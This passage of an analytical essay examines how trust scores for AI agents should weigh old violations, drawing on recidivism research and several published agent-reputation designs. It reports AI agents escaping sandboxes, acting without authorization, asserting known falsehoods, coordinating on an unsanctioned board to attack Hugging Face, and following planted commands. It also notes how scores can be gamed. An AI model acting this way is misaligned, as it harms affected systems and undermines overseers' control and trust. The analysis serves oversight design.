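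Leaving out sensitive facts can make risk estimates less accurate. Bushway lists age, criminal record, race and sex as the four best predictors of risk among people who have offended. A model that omits sex will overstate women's risk, including the warehouse applicant's, and understate men's. A model that includes race would be more accurate on paper, but it would penalize people for their race.

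A model is harder to explain than a fixed time limit. FMCSA considered a statistical model that would infer each firm's safety from its pattern of violations, but rejected it as too complex and not accurate enough at finding the firms that need attention. Several trade groups agreed, partly because they wanted a score they could explain to drivers.

### Choosing a half-life from data

A designer who wants something simpler than a Cox model can fit a half-life to past records. The method has four steps, shown here with invented data on haulage firms that have had a violation.

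1. **Measure the risk by clean period.** Group the inspections by how many clean ones the firm had passed since its last violation, and work out the share in each group that found a new violation. RAND reproduces a graph of this kind for everyone convicted in the Netherlands in 1977, with years in place of inspections.
2. **Subtract the baseline.** Here, inspectors find a violation in 4 percent of inspections of firms that have no record. Only the risk above 4 percent is due to the old violation.
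3. **Fit a curve to the excess.** Plot the logarithm of the excess against the number of clean inspections. If the points lie close to a straight line, one half-life describes the data.
4. **Test the curve on later data.** Use it to predict violations in years that played no part in the fitting.

| Clean inspections since the last violation | Inspections | New violations | Rate | Excess over 4 percent |
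|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 2,000 | 200 | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| 6 to 11 | 1,500 | 114 | 7.6% | 3.6 |
| 12 to 17 | 1,200 | 74 | 6.2% | 2.2 |
| 18 to 23 | 1,000 | 53 | 5.3% | 1.3 |

The excess falls by about 40 percent from each row to the next, so the points lie close to a line. The fitted curve starts at 7.4 percentage points and halves every eight inspections. If the customer tolerates one point of extra risk, the violation should stop counting after about 24 clean inspections.

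Fitting the same kind of curve to the raw rates, without subtracting the baseline, gives a half-life of about 20 inspections, more than twice as long, because the raw rate falls towards 4 percent rather than zero. The firm would then continue to be penalized for a risk that it shares with every other firm.

The last row is also uncertain. With 53 violations in 1,000 inspections, the true excess could plausibly be anything from zero to 2.7 points. The data therefore can't show whether the risk eventually returns to normal or stays slightly above it, as it did for people with an old arrest in New York. A designer who suspects a lasting gap can add a constant to the curve, but will need many more old cases to estimate that constant.

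The designer might test the curve by fitting it to records from 2021 to 2023 and then using it, unchanged, to predict violations in later inspections. If it predicts 76 violations in 1,000 inspections and inspectors find 74, the half-life still works. If they find 110, firms, inspectors or the rules have changed. The designer should also make the same predictions with a fixed window and with stepped weights. If a simpler rule predicts nearly as well, there is a good case for using it, because firms can check the result themselves.

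Even this test will miss some errors. If customers drop firms as soon as they have a violation, the worst firms may go out of business, and the data will come mostly from better ones. The fitted half-life will then be too short for a firm that has just had its first violation. Combining different kinds of violation causes a similar error, because a faulty brake light and a falsified logbook may lose predictive value at different speeds. Separate half-lives solve this only if each kind is common enough to measure, and GAO found that violations of most truck-safety rules are not.

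## How trust scores for AI agents treat old violations

Three designs published in 2026 show how much trust scores for AI agents differ in their half-lives and recovery rules. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that companies can install now. Progressive Trust is one author's proposal for an internet standard. Cairn is a public rating service built by researchers in Chicago, who tested its scoring rule in simulation. Nobody has shown that the numbers in these designs match how agents behave.

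### Microsoft's toolkit: 22 successes

Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* (2026) gives each agent a score from 0 to 1,000, made up of five components: policy compliance and security (25 percent each), output quality (20 percent), and efficiency and collaboration (15 percent each). Each component is a moving average in which a good event counts as 100 and a bad one as 0. Each new event has a weight of 0.1, and the previous average has a weight of 0.9.

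Suppose the payments agent has a perfect compliance component when the security software refuses its request for the payroll file, and the company records the refusal as a policy violation. The component falls from 100 to 90, which takes 25 points off the total score. Each success then restores a tenth of the missing points. About 12 of the 25 points are still missing after 7 successes, and 2.5 after 22. The toolkit allows up to 100 calls a minute, so an agent with short tasks could finish 22 in 13 seconds.

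Those tasks don't have to involve any temptation to break the rules. The software raises an agent's policy compliance score whenever a task succeeds, but when a task fails it lowers only the output quality score. Microsoft's reason is that an agent can fail while following the rules. But an agent can also succeed by breaking them, and if nobody notices, its compliance score goes up.

Twenty-two clean tasks are also very weak evidence. In the invented company where 30 percent of agents are 100 times as likely as the rest to open a forbidden file, an agent that has just opened one has a 98 percent probability of being in that group. After 22 more chances without a violation, the probability is still 98 percent.

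How long the violation counts also depends on how the programmer records it. If the programmer records the refusal as a security event, it lowers the security component. Ordinary successes don't restore that component; only security events in which the agent stays within its limits do. The sample program at the end of the tutorial records a request refused by a policy rule in the audit log but doesn't count it in the score.

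A moving average also doesn't distinguish a single violation from regular ones. If an agent broke a rule in every tenth action, its compliance component would move between 85 and 94. If its other components were perfect, its total would never drop below about 960, and Microsoft puts agents above 900 in the highest tier, "verified partner".

### Quarantine and idle hours

A separate monitor could stop such an agent. It quarantines any agent that makes more than 100 calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row, or has 10 requests refused for lack of permission. The quarantine ends after 15 minutes unless an administrator ends it sooner.

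A fifteen-minute pause is reasonable for an agent stuck in a loop because another service has crashed. It doesn't show whether a misbehaving agent has improved, because an agent that can't act has no chance to misbehave. The pause is useful if someone investigates during it, which is unlikely in the middle of the night.

Another module in the toolkit subtracts 2 points for every hour without a good result. An agent with 800 points that stops work at six on Friday evening and starts again at nine on Monday morning loses 126 points and falls below the 700 needed for the "trusted" tier. A violation of medium severity subtracts 50 points, and each good result adds back 5. A day without work subtracts 48 points, almost as much as a medium violation.

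Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* describes different rules for the same toolkit:

| | Moving average (tutorial) | Idle-time module (tutorial) | Calibration guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after a violation | 90 percent after 22 successes | 50 points after 10 good results | 10 points a day |
| 800 points, after an idle weekend | 800 | 674 | 800 |
| 800 points, after 30 idle days | 800 | 100 | 754 |

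In the guide, an agent's score starts to decay only after seven idle days. The decay stops at a floor set by the agent's tier (500 points for a trusted agent), so that planned downtime doesn't lock the agent out. A quarantined agent stays suspended until a person reinstates it with a score of 300. Violations count if they fall within the last seven days or the last 1,000 actions, whichever is longer, and an agent must wait at least seven days before it can move up a tier. These rules are much harder to exploit with a burst of easy tasks.

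The table's floor of 100 comes from Microsoft's draft specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), which otherwise uses the tutorial's numbers. A new agent starts at 500, so an agent that has been idle for a month would score higher if its owner registered it again under a new name.

The rules also differ by programming language. In Microsoft's Rust version (*reward_support.rs*), idle time has no effect, but a score below 200 marks the agent as revoked, and the scoring engine has no function that removes the mark. Nine violations in a row would revoke a new agent with no other results, and it could later earn a score of 900 and still be revoked. The TypeScript version uses what Microsoft calls Bayesian trust scoring. A company's choice of programming language can therefore affect how long its agents' violations count, probably without anyone intending it. Microsoft's package, *AgentMesh*,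 is labeled a public preview that may still change, so Microsoft may yet reconcile these rules.

Under Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), another draft specification, a company that revokes its trust in an agent sets the agent's score to 0 but keeps the record for auditors.

### Progressive Trust: drifting back to neutral

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a standard for how an agent's authority should depend on its conduct. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Submitting a draft doesn't make it a standard, and this one expires in March 2027.

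Sato scores five qualities from 0 to 1, using signed logs that the agent can't edit. Each score starts at a baseline of 0.5 and drifts back towards it when no new evidence arrives:

| Quality | Question | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Does the agent's stated confidence match the results? | 60 days |
| Judgment | Does it ask a person for help at the right moments? | 45 days |
| Adaptability | Does it adjust after a refusal? | 45 days |
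| Effectiveness | Does it finish what it starts? | 30 days |
| Precision | Does it avoid steps it later has to reverse? | 30 days |

Suppose the payments agent's effectiveness score has fallen to 0.1, and its owner then switches it off. The gap between its score and the baseline of 0.5 halves every 30 days, so the score rises to 0.30 after 30 days, 0.40 after 60 and 0.45 after 90. Nobody has repaired or tested the agent, but its score is now close to a new agent's. An agent switched off with a score of 0.9 would fall to 0.55 in the same 90 days.

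The draft contains two rules that conflict when a score is below the baseline and there is no new evidence. One forbids the score to increase. The other, which Sato calls symmetry, makes it rise towards the baseline. The half-life rule agrees with symmetry, since it requires the gap to shrink by at least half in each half-life. With a baseline of 0.5 and a 30-day half-life, a score of 0.1 must reach at least 0.3 after 30 days under the half-life rule, but can't exceed 0.1 under the first rule. Two programmers could each follow part of the draft and build systems that treat the same agent in opposite ways.

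Sato's worked example doesn't settle the question, because all its scores are above the baseline. Its figures also don't match the half-lives. After 45 idle days, it gives 0.74 for self-assessment, 0.685 for effectiveness and 0.715 for precision, while steady halving gives 0.69, 0.63 and 0.65. Sato describes the figures as illustrative, but anyone testing software against them would be using the wrong values.

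The rule against unexplained increases is the better one to keep. An idle agent gives no evidence that it has improved, whereas a person who stays out of trouble for years may have changed. The score need not stay at 0.1, since the agent can raise it with supervised work.

The drift does less harm than it might, because other conditions control promotion. Sato's system can recommend more authority only if:

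- all five scores are above the operator's thresholds and none is declining
- each score rests on at least 20 sessions
- no strongly negative event has occurred in the last 30 days, such as a session that ended because of a policy violation.

A person must then approve the recommendation, and operators can't switch off that requirement.

Operators can also write access rules that use the scores directly, without a new approval each time. Sato's sample rules require minimum scores of 0.70 to 0.80. Since waiting can't lift a score above 0.5, no agent can meet those rules by staying idle. But waiting can help an agent get past a lower limit. If an operator restricts agents with scores below 0.4, an agent at 0.1 with a 30-day half-life reaches 0.4 after 60 idle days.

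The 30-day look-back has a similar weakness. It counts calendar days, so an owner can make old violations drop out of it by switching the agent off for a month. Counting the last 30 days on which the agent was active, or its last few hundred sessions, would prevent this.

Sato also allows automatic cuts in authority only for the mildest concerns. After a strongly negative event, a person must approve the cut, so the agent may keep its authority until someone responds. Requiring approval protects owners from false alarms, but it delays cuts after serious events, when speed matters most.

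### Cairn: a half-life of three days

Agents on the open internet often deal with tools and other agents they have never used. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe a service where agents can look up others' experiences and add their own ratings. Each rating runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and has a weight of up to 1, depending on how good the evidence is.

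Cairn uses a version of the Beta model:

1. Everything new starts with two counts, α and β, both equal to 1.
2. As time passes, the part of each count above 1 halves every three days.
3. A rating *s* with weight *w* adds *w* × *s* to α and *w* × (1 − *s*) to β.
4. The average is μ = α / (α + β), and the amount of evidence is *n* = α + β − 2.
5. The confidence is *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3), and the score is *c* × μ + (1 − *c*) × 0.5.

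A new agent starts with a score of 0.5. If it receives one rating of 0 at full weight, β rises to 2, the average becomes 1/3 and the confidence 1/4, so the score is 0.083 + 0.375, or 0.458. Chard and colleagues intended the worst possible rating to have this small an effect, because the raters are strangers and some of them will lie.

The score falls a long way only when several raters agree, and it doesn't stay down for long. Here is an agent that receives ten ratings of 0 on one day and none afterwards:

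| Days since the ratings | Ratings' remaining weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Cairn doesn't recommend anything with a confidence below 0.3, so after nine days it treats this agent as one with too little data. Another agent that looks this one up directly still gets the score, with a warning that the confidence is low.

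Such a short half-life makes sense for some of what Cairn rates. A website that was down on Monday may work well on Thursday, so a week-old complaint about it is worth little. A short half-life also limits the damage from false ratings, since an attacker has to keep submitting them to hold a score down. But Cairn uses the same default half-life for an agent's tendency to follow hidden commands, which doesn't go away in three days unless someone changes the agent.

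### Why a strict filter misses liars

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring rule in a simulation where agents choose, use and rate other agents. Some agents always gave wrong answers, while others behaved well at first and then turned bad. The scores exposed the second kind in 95 percent of cases before the simulation ended, and in the remaining cases when it ran longer.

When agents chose partners in proportion to their scores, the bad ones went through a cycle. An exposed agent got little work, so it received few new ratings and the old ones faded. As its score recovered, other agents began to use it again, and the score fell only after they had received wrong answers and given it bad ratings. With the default settings, the agent in the table above would go from one fifth as likely to be chosen as an agent with a score of 0.9 to about half as likely in nine days.

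A simple remedy would be to refuse to use any agent with a low score. Chard and colleagues compared this with two other ways of choosing and measured each with an F1 score, which combines two questions. Precision is the share of agents labeled as liars that really are liars. Recall is the share of all liars that get the label. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so it is 1 when every label is right and close to 0 if either share is close to 0.

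| How agents choose a partner | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring scores | 1.00 |
| In proportion to scores | 0.94 |
| Only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

A system that never accused an honest agent would get an F1 of 0.07 if it caught fewer than 4 in 100 liars. The filter fails because nobody uses an agent whose score falls below the threshold, so nobody rates it, and the system never collects enough ratings to be confident that it is a liar. An innocent agent can't prove itself honest for the same reason. Without new ratings, its score rises back towards 0.5 but never reaches it.

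F1 measures whether the labels are right but not the harm done while collecting the evidence, so these figures don't show that random choice is best. Random choice catches every liar because it keeps sending them work, which lets them keep doing harm. A company could get the same evidence without that harm by giving low-scoring agents tasks whose answers it already knows.

The simulation also shows that the score depends on honest raters. False ratings do little damage while dishonest raters are a minority, but as they approach half of all raters, the system wrongly labels nearly every honest agent.

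Even accurate warnings can be hard to find. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's live records using descriptions of 894 past tasks. The tool or data source used for a task appeared in the top five results 34 percent of the time if most of its ratings were bad, and 72 percent of the time otherwise. Descriptions of failures resemble a new task less closely than descriptions of successes do. An agent that finds no complaints should therefore not take that as a sign of safety.

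### Which scores fade, and towards what

Among smaller designs, AEGIS's *AGP-1 Trust Model & Actor Reputation* lowers an idle agent's score towards zero with a half-life of 180 days. In *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which protects the shared memory of a group of agents, time has no effect on trust. The table shows how being switched off for 30 days would affect the scores of a good agent and a bad one, with Microsoft's scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

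| Design | Good agent, starting at 0.90 | Bad agent, starting at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, moving average | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Microsoft, idle-time module | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sato, 30-day half-life | 0.70 | 0.35, or 0.20 under the rule against increases |
| Chard and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AEGIS | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Bhardwaj | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Lowering a good agent's score while it is idle is a precaution, because its model, its tools or the systems around it may have changed. If nothing has changed, the owner loses only some time to extra checks. Raising a bad agent's score while it is idle assumes that something has improved, and if that is wrong, the mistake may harm someone other than the owner. The two changes therefore need separate justifications, which is easy to overlook when a single half-life governs both.

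AEGIS gives the rehabilitation of low-trust actors as one reason for its score decay, but decay towards zero lowers their scores further. A score of 0.2 falls to 0.14 after 90 idle days. Actors can regain trust only through other rules, such as one that adds 0.03 points for seven days without a violation.

Letting a score drift towards 0.5 treats an agent with an old violation the same as one that nobody has ever seen, although the two probably differ in risk. The score should drift towards the average conduct of agents with a similar record, but none of these designers had the data for that.

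ACGP's *Trust System* records distrust separately from an agent's general record. A flagged action adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the agent's "trust debt", depending on severity, and the debt shrinks by 5 percent a day, a half-life of about two weeks. After 30 days, a serious flag counts about as much as a new minor one. Keeping the debt separate lets an administrator see that an agent has both a good general record and a recent serious flag, which a single score would average together. But the debt shrinks over time even if the agent has done no work.

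If a score changes only in response to events, the choice of events matters as much as the formula. In *SuperLocalMemory*, a write that contradicts known facts lowers an agent's score by 0.02 and a consistent one raises it by 0.01, so it takes more than one good write to offset a bad one. The effect of each event also shrinks as an agent's history grows, and is halved after 100 events. This steadies the score, but it also means the score falls more slowly when an agent with a long history starts to misbehave. In a simulation that used a Beta model instead, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began to write false content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system blocks agents.

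*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* has the strictest rule about which events count. Trust changes only when an outside check has confirmed whether the agent was right, and each field has its own score, so good work in coding can't make up for a bad record in medicine. For high-stakes decisions, it uses a cautious estimate that penalizes small samples, so an agent that was right 9 times out of 10 gets 0.60, while one that was right 90 times out of 100 gets 0.83. Under these rules, only confirmed good conduct around restricted files would help the payments agent recover from its violation, so its 22 paid invoices would not count.

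Someone who buys a score may not know which of these rules produced it. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), another one-author Internet-Draft, recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when an agent makes a purchase and no more than a day old when it only reads data. This limits the age of the calculation but not the age of the violations it counts. Hood leaves the formula to whoever issues the score but asks them to publish it. A June version, IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), expects credit bureaus such as TransUnion to score agents with proprietary formulas. An agent's owner might then be unable to find out how long a violation counts.

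### No measured rate of repeat violations

Microsoft, Sato, and Chard and colleagues don't report how often a deployed agent that has broken a rule breaks one again, and neither do the developers of the smaller designs. Without that figure, nobody can say whether a half-life should be three days or 180 days, and these designs include both. Sato gives a reason for each half-life, for example that self-assessment is a stable property of an agent's design, but no data.

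The largest set of real ratings comes from Chard and colleagues, who had a language model rate three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 10 percent of the agents had low average ratings, mostly for lazy or self-promoting comments. The model also found 18 attempts to plant commands for other agents to follow. The study was a single snapshot, so it doesn't show whether the same agents did it again. Even if a follow-up found no repeats among those 18, the true rate of repetition could still be as high as 15 percent.

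The logs these systems keep could show how quickly an old violation stops predicting new ones. A researcher could count the actions between each agent's first recorded violation and its next, as Blumstein and Nakamura counted years until the next arrest. The researcher could then compare the violation rate after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 clean actions with the rate among agents with no earlier violation. Cairn's log is particularly suitable because rerunning it always gives the same scores. One could replay it with half-lives of 3, 30 and 180 days and see which best predicts the next rating.

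Two problems would remain. First, agents with low scores get less work, so they would have fewer chances to commit another violation, and their records would look better than their conduct. Counting actions instead of days partly corrects for this. But these agents may also get only easy, closely supervised work, so the researcher would have to let a random selection of them keep their normal tasks in a setting where mistakes do no harm. Second, the researcher would have to be sure that the later entries describe the same agent, which is hard if the owner has since changed the agent's model.

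## Whose record it is when accounts, copies and models change

A trust score is useful only if its old entries describe the person or agent asking for permission now. The warehouse applicant's date of birth and fingerprints don't change, so a court can usually tell that a seven-year-old conviction is hers. It is harder to tell whether an old entry belongs to the payments agent, because its owner can replace its account in a minute, its developer may retrain its model next month, and perhaps fifty copies of it are doing the same work.

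### What free names cost newcomers

In the 1990s a woman in an online support group claimed to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. That group expelled her too, and she joined another, where she said she was dying of AIDS. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, use her case to ask how such easy name changes harm everyone else.

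In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and in each round some leave and newcomers take their places. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

When names are permanent, players can make cheating unprofitable by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can come back as a newcomer and escape the punishment. Newcomers therefore have to do worse than established players, or everyone would cheat and change names.

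Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time to deter players from cheating and then changing names. A newcomer averages −0.05 points in the first round and an established player 1.06, a gap of 1.11. A cheater has a 90 percent chance of still being in the game next round, so changing names loses them 1 point on average, the same amount they gain by cheating.

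This penalty also falls on genuine newcomers, and the group loses about 5 percent of the points it could have had. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes. For example, if everyone stopped cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheated, newcomers would not be penalized, but a single mistyped key would end all cooperation.

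The AGENTCAP scoring rule charges no such price, because a new agent can send money at once.

### Keeping a good name or cashing it in

In this game, a good reputation doesn't increase what a player can gain by cheating, but in a real market it does, because customers trust a well-rated agent with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money it handles and start again under a new name.

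In their simulations, the fee is 6 percent of the money handled, and a thief can take 70 percent. Starting again costs 5 percent of the most business an agent can attract, and a new name attracts only 1 percent of it. Say that the most is $100,000 a month, and that the owner values each month's income at 90 percent of the previous month's. Future fees are then worth ten times one month's fee. In the simplest case, where reputations change so slowly that a new agent stays small, the choice looks like this:

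| Business a month | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $2,540 |
| $44,600 | $26,760 | $26,760 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 |

The small agent stays honest and the large one steals. In this case, temptation grows with reputation whenever

θ(1 − β) > *f*,

where θ is the share a thief can take, β is the value of next month's income relative to this month's, and *f* is the fee. Here the left side is 0.07 and the fee is 0.06. If the owner valued next month's income at 95 percent, the left side would be 0.035, and the largest agent would give up $120,000 in future fees to gain about $66,000. An owner who plans to close the business soon has a low β, and a high score then shows mainly how much there is to steal.

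A forfeitable deposit can change the result. Suppose the market holds a deposit of 10 percent of the money an agent handles and keeps it if the agent steals. Suppose also that locking up the deposit costs the owner 3 percent of its value a month. For the largest agent, honesty is then worth $57,000 and theft about $55,500.

The deposit is enough only because new names attract little business. If a new name immediately brought in $50,000 a month, the owner could steal $35,000 every month under a different name. After losing a $5,000 deposit and paying $5,000 to start again, the owner would keep $25,000, compared with $2,850 from honest work.

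Deposits also have drawbacks. Gatta and colleagues find that honest agents put less effort into quality when the required deposit is larger. If the money could earn a good return elsewhere, a larger deposit can even make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to steal, though in the simplest case it never leads an honest agent to do so. Paying interest on deposits reduces both problems. Someone also has to decide when an agent has forfeited its deposit. An entry fee requires no such decision, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep poor people out.

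Gatta and colleagues find that theft is worthwhile in more situations if the agent keeps its name with a lower rating than if it has to start again under a new one, because it also keeps its long history. Under Microsoft's moving average, an agent that stole once could keep nearly all of its reputation.

### Why a longer memory may not deter

The owner of an agent with a bad record can wait until the record stops counting or register the agent under a new name. An owner who picks the cheaper option faces a penalty of

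min(*L* × *T*, *R*),

where *L* is what the record costs per day, *T* is the number of days it counts, and *R* is the full cost of a new identity, including any restrictions on newcomers.

Suppose the payments agent's low score means that a person has to approve every transfer, at a cost of $200 a day. A new account costs $50 and needs the same approvals for three days, so *R* is $650.

| The violation counts for | Penalty if the name is permanent | Penalty if a new identity costs $650 | Penalty if a new identity is free and trusted at once |
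|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| 3 days | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| 30 days | $6,000 | $650 | $0 |
| 1 year | $73,000 | $650 | $0 |

Extending the memory beyond a little over three days adds nothing to the deterrent. For a one-year memory to work, the company would have to restrict every new account for about a year, which is the burden on newcomers that Friedman and Resnick describe. The company therefore has to choose the look-back period and the restrictions on newcomers together. If re-registration is easy, a long memory mostly penalizes owners who keep their names, who are probably the more honest ones.

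When owners can escape a bad record by opening a new account, new accounts become riskier on average. Suppose 100 accounts open in a month. Ninety belong to genuine newcomers, 5 percent of whom will commit a violation, and ten belong to owners escaping a bad record, half of whom will. The average risk is 9.5 percent, nearly twice that of the newcomers, and a company that can't tell the two groups apart has to treat them alike.

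### The account and what is behind it

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent identity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. According to Gatta and colleagues, each agent has a token, a unique blockchain entry that shows which address controls the agent, and clients attach their feedback to that token. The token identifies an account but doesn't tie it to a verified person or company. An owner could replace the model behind a well-rated token, and customers would still see the old model's ratings.

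*ERC-8259*, a draft for another Ethereum standard, adds a fingerprint of the model to each identity. It leaves open whether an identity may carry over when the model is upgraded. In the public discussion, one developer suggested that the simplest rule is for every new model to start from nothing. The draft's author, who posts as ibonon, listed three options: an identity permanently tied to one model, a chain of versions in which each inherits part of the previous one's reputation, and a new identity after any major change.

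A fingerprint of the model still leaves out much of what shapes an agent's behavior. The payments agent's request for the payroll file could have had several causes:

- Its weights, the numbers that training produced, may make it prone to follow hidden commands.
- Its instructions may tell it to collect any file that could help.
- Its tools may include a file browser that it doesn't need.
- Its operator, the company that runs it, may feed it invoices from strangers without filtering them.

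None of this can be learned from the agent's sign-in key, yet a score for an account or wallet is a score for whoever holds that key. Agent Health Monitor, a service that has scored about 20,000 agents' wallets, said in the same discussion that it judges how wallets behave and does not look at models. It attaches a confidence level to each score so that users don't mistake a short history for a bad one. A confidence level would also suit a newly upgraded agent.

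### When a new version replaces the old one

In November 2026 Anthropic reported tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model away from everything outside it. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A trust score that carried Mythos 5's record over to Mythos 5.2 unchanged would overstate the newer model's risk more than twelvefold, unless Mythos 5.2 behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

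An old record can make a new model look more trustworthy than it is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. A company that assumed it was as honest as earlier models would have trusted it too much.

Letting a new version inherit part of the old record is a compromise. Suppose that testers ran 100 scenarios on the old version and saw 39 violations. The table shows the estimated violation rate for the new version under three rules:

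| Tests of the new version | Start from nothing | Inherit a tenth of the old record | Inherit all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No estimate | 39% | 39% |
| 10, with no violations | 0% | 20% | 35% |
| 100, with 3 violations | 3% | 6% | 21% |
| 1,000, with 31 violations | 3.1% | 3.5% | 6.4% |

A new version that starts with no record is judged too generously after ten tests, while one that inherits its predecessor's full record is still judged too harshly after a thousand. Inheriting a tenth of the record keeps some caution at first, and the new evidence soon outweighs it. Developers could find the right share by checking how well each version's rate predicted the next one's. The sandbox figures suggest a small share, because Opus 5.5, a different model, had a rate of 3.3 percent, much closer to Mythos 5.2's than Mythos 5's was.

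An operator can also repeat the situation that led to the old violation. The company can give the new version the same invoice with the same hidden command as many times as necessary, whereas an employer can't put the warehouse applicant back in the shop where she stole. A developer in the *ERC-8259* discussion raised the similar idea of rerunning all of an agent's past interactions to see what changes.

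The same weights can also have two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. If Mythos misbehaved, Fable would probably have the same tendency, but its safeguards might stop it from acting on that tendency.

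### One copy's violation and all the others

A violation by one copy of an AI agent is evidence about every copy with the same weights and setup, whereas a person's theft is not evidence about his neighbor, because each copy is about equally likely to do the same thing in the same situation.

Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 runs in UK AISI's tests, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests*. The 34 clean runs came from the same model, so they aren't evidence of better-behaved agents. If the situations were similar, the best estimate of the chance of unauthorized action in the next run is 21 percent, however the previous run went. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent.

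If a company runs fifty copies of the payments agent and scores each one separately, the copy that asked for the payroll file drops to 0.56 and the other 49 stay at 0.8. The company then blocks one copy and may pass the same invoice to another. A shared record would restrict all fifty until someone fixed the problem.

Sharing a record among identical copies also helps good agents. If misbehavior is rare, 100 chances to misbehave without an incident are little evidence about one copy, but fifty copies with 100 such chances each have a shared record of 5,000, which is strong evidence. This works only if the copies face varied situations. The shared record also doesn't cover what each copy has stored in its own memory. If an attacker plants a command in one copy's memory, the problem belongs to that copy alone.

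### Dividing the blame among 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

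Splitting one violation equally among the 700 agents would make each share too small to affect any score, while charging each agent with a full violation would make one connected event look like 700 separate ones. A court judging people would look for leaders, and this group had some. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that originated with it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agent that founded the board handed its work to a successor as its computing budget ran low.

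But each of these agents existed only during its run. A bad score for the coordinator would predict nothing, because the coordinator will never act again. The record is useful only if it belongs to something that lasts, such as the models, the test setup or OpenAI.

The relevant figure for the models is the share of agents that joined when they had the chance, which was 700 of 1,200, or 58 percent. The thousands that never found the board had no such chance, so their clean logs are not evidence of better behavior. Because the agents ran on several models, a fair record needs a separate rate for each. Even those rates may reflect how the models behave in a group more than what one would do alone, since the 700 were reading each other's messages and did not decide independently.

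The setup was also at fault. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the isolation failed. METR found that many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. As the operator, OpenAI is responsible for both errors.

### Separate records for model, configuration and operator

These cases suggest keeping three records for each agent, with a different reset rule for each:

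| Record | What it covers | Who shares it | What resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The tendencies of one version of the weights | Every copy, at every company | Any change to the weights, though the new version inherits a small part of the old record until enough tests replace it |
| Configuration | Instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and stored memory | Every copy with the same setup | A repair, confirmed by repeating the situation that led to the violation |
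| Operator | How a company or person sets up its agents, watches them and responds to trouble | All of that operator's agents, under any name | Time and observed good conduct, but never a new key, account or model |

The key would have no record of its own and would only point to the three records. The software that decides whether to allow an action would use the worst of the three, so a violation that appears in all of them would count only once, and an operator's good record could not make up for a model's bad one.

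Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that can test this scheme, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The same outside partner built all four tests, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe.

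That pattern counts heavily against the configuration and the partner. Reconnecting the tests properly would clear the configuration, but the partner's record would still show four failures. The models' records would also keep the intrusions, because closing the connection doesn't change how a model behaves when it wrongly believes that nothing is real. A single record per agent would probably lose either the partner's mistake or the models' conduct.

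An operator could change one word of an agent's instructions and claim a new configuration, so resetting the agent's record depends on a repeated test, not on the change itself. A rival could also damage a model's record at every other company by provoking its own copy into misbehaving. The record should therefore count only verified violations, relative to the number of observed chances to commit them.

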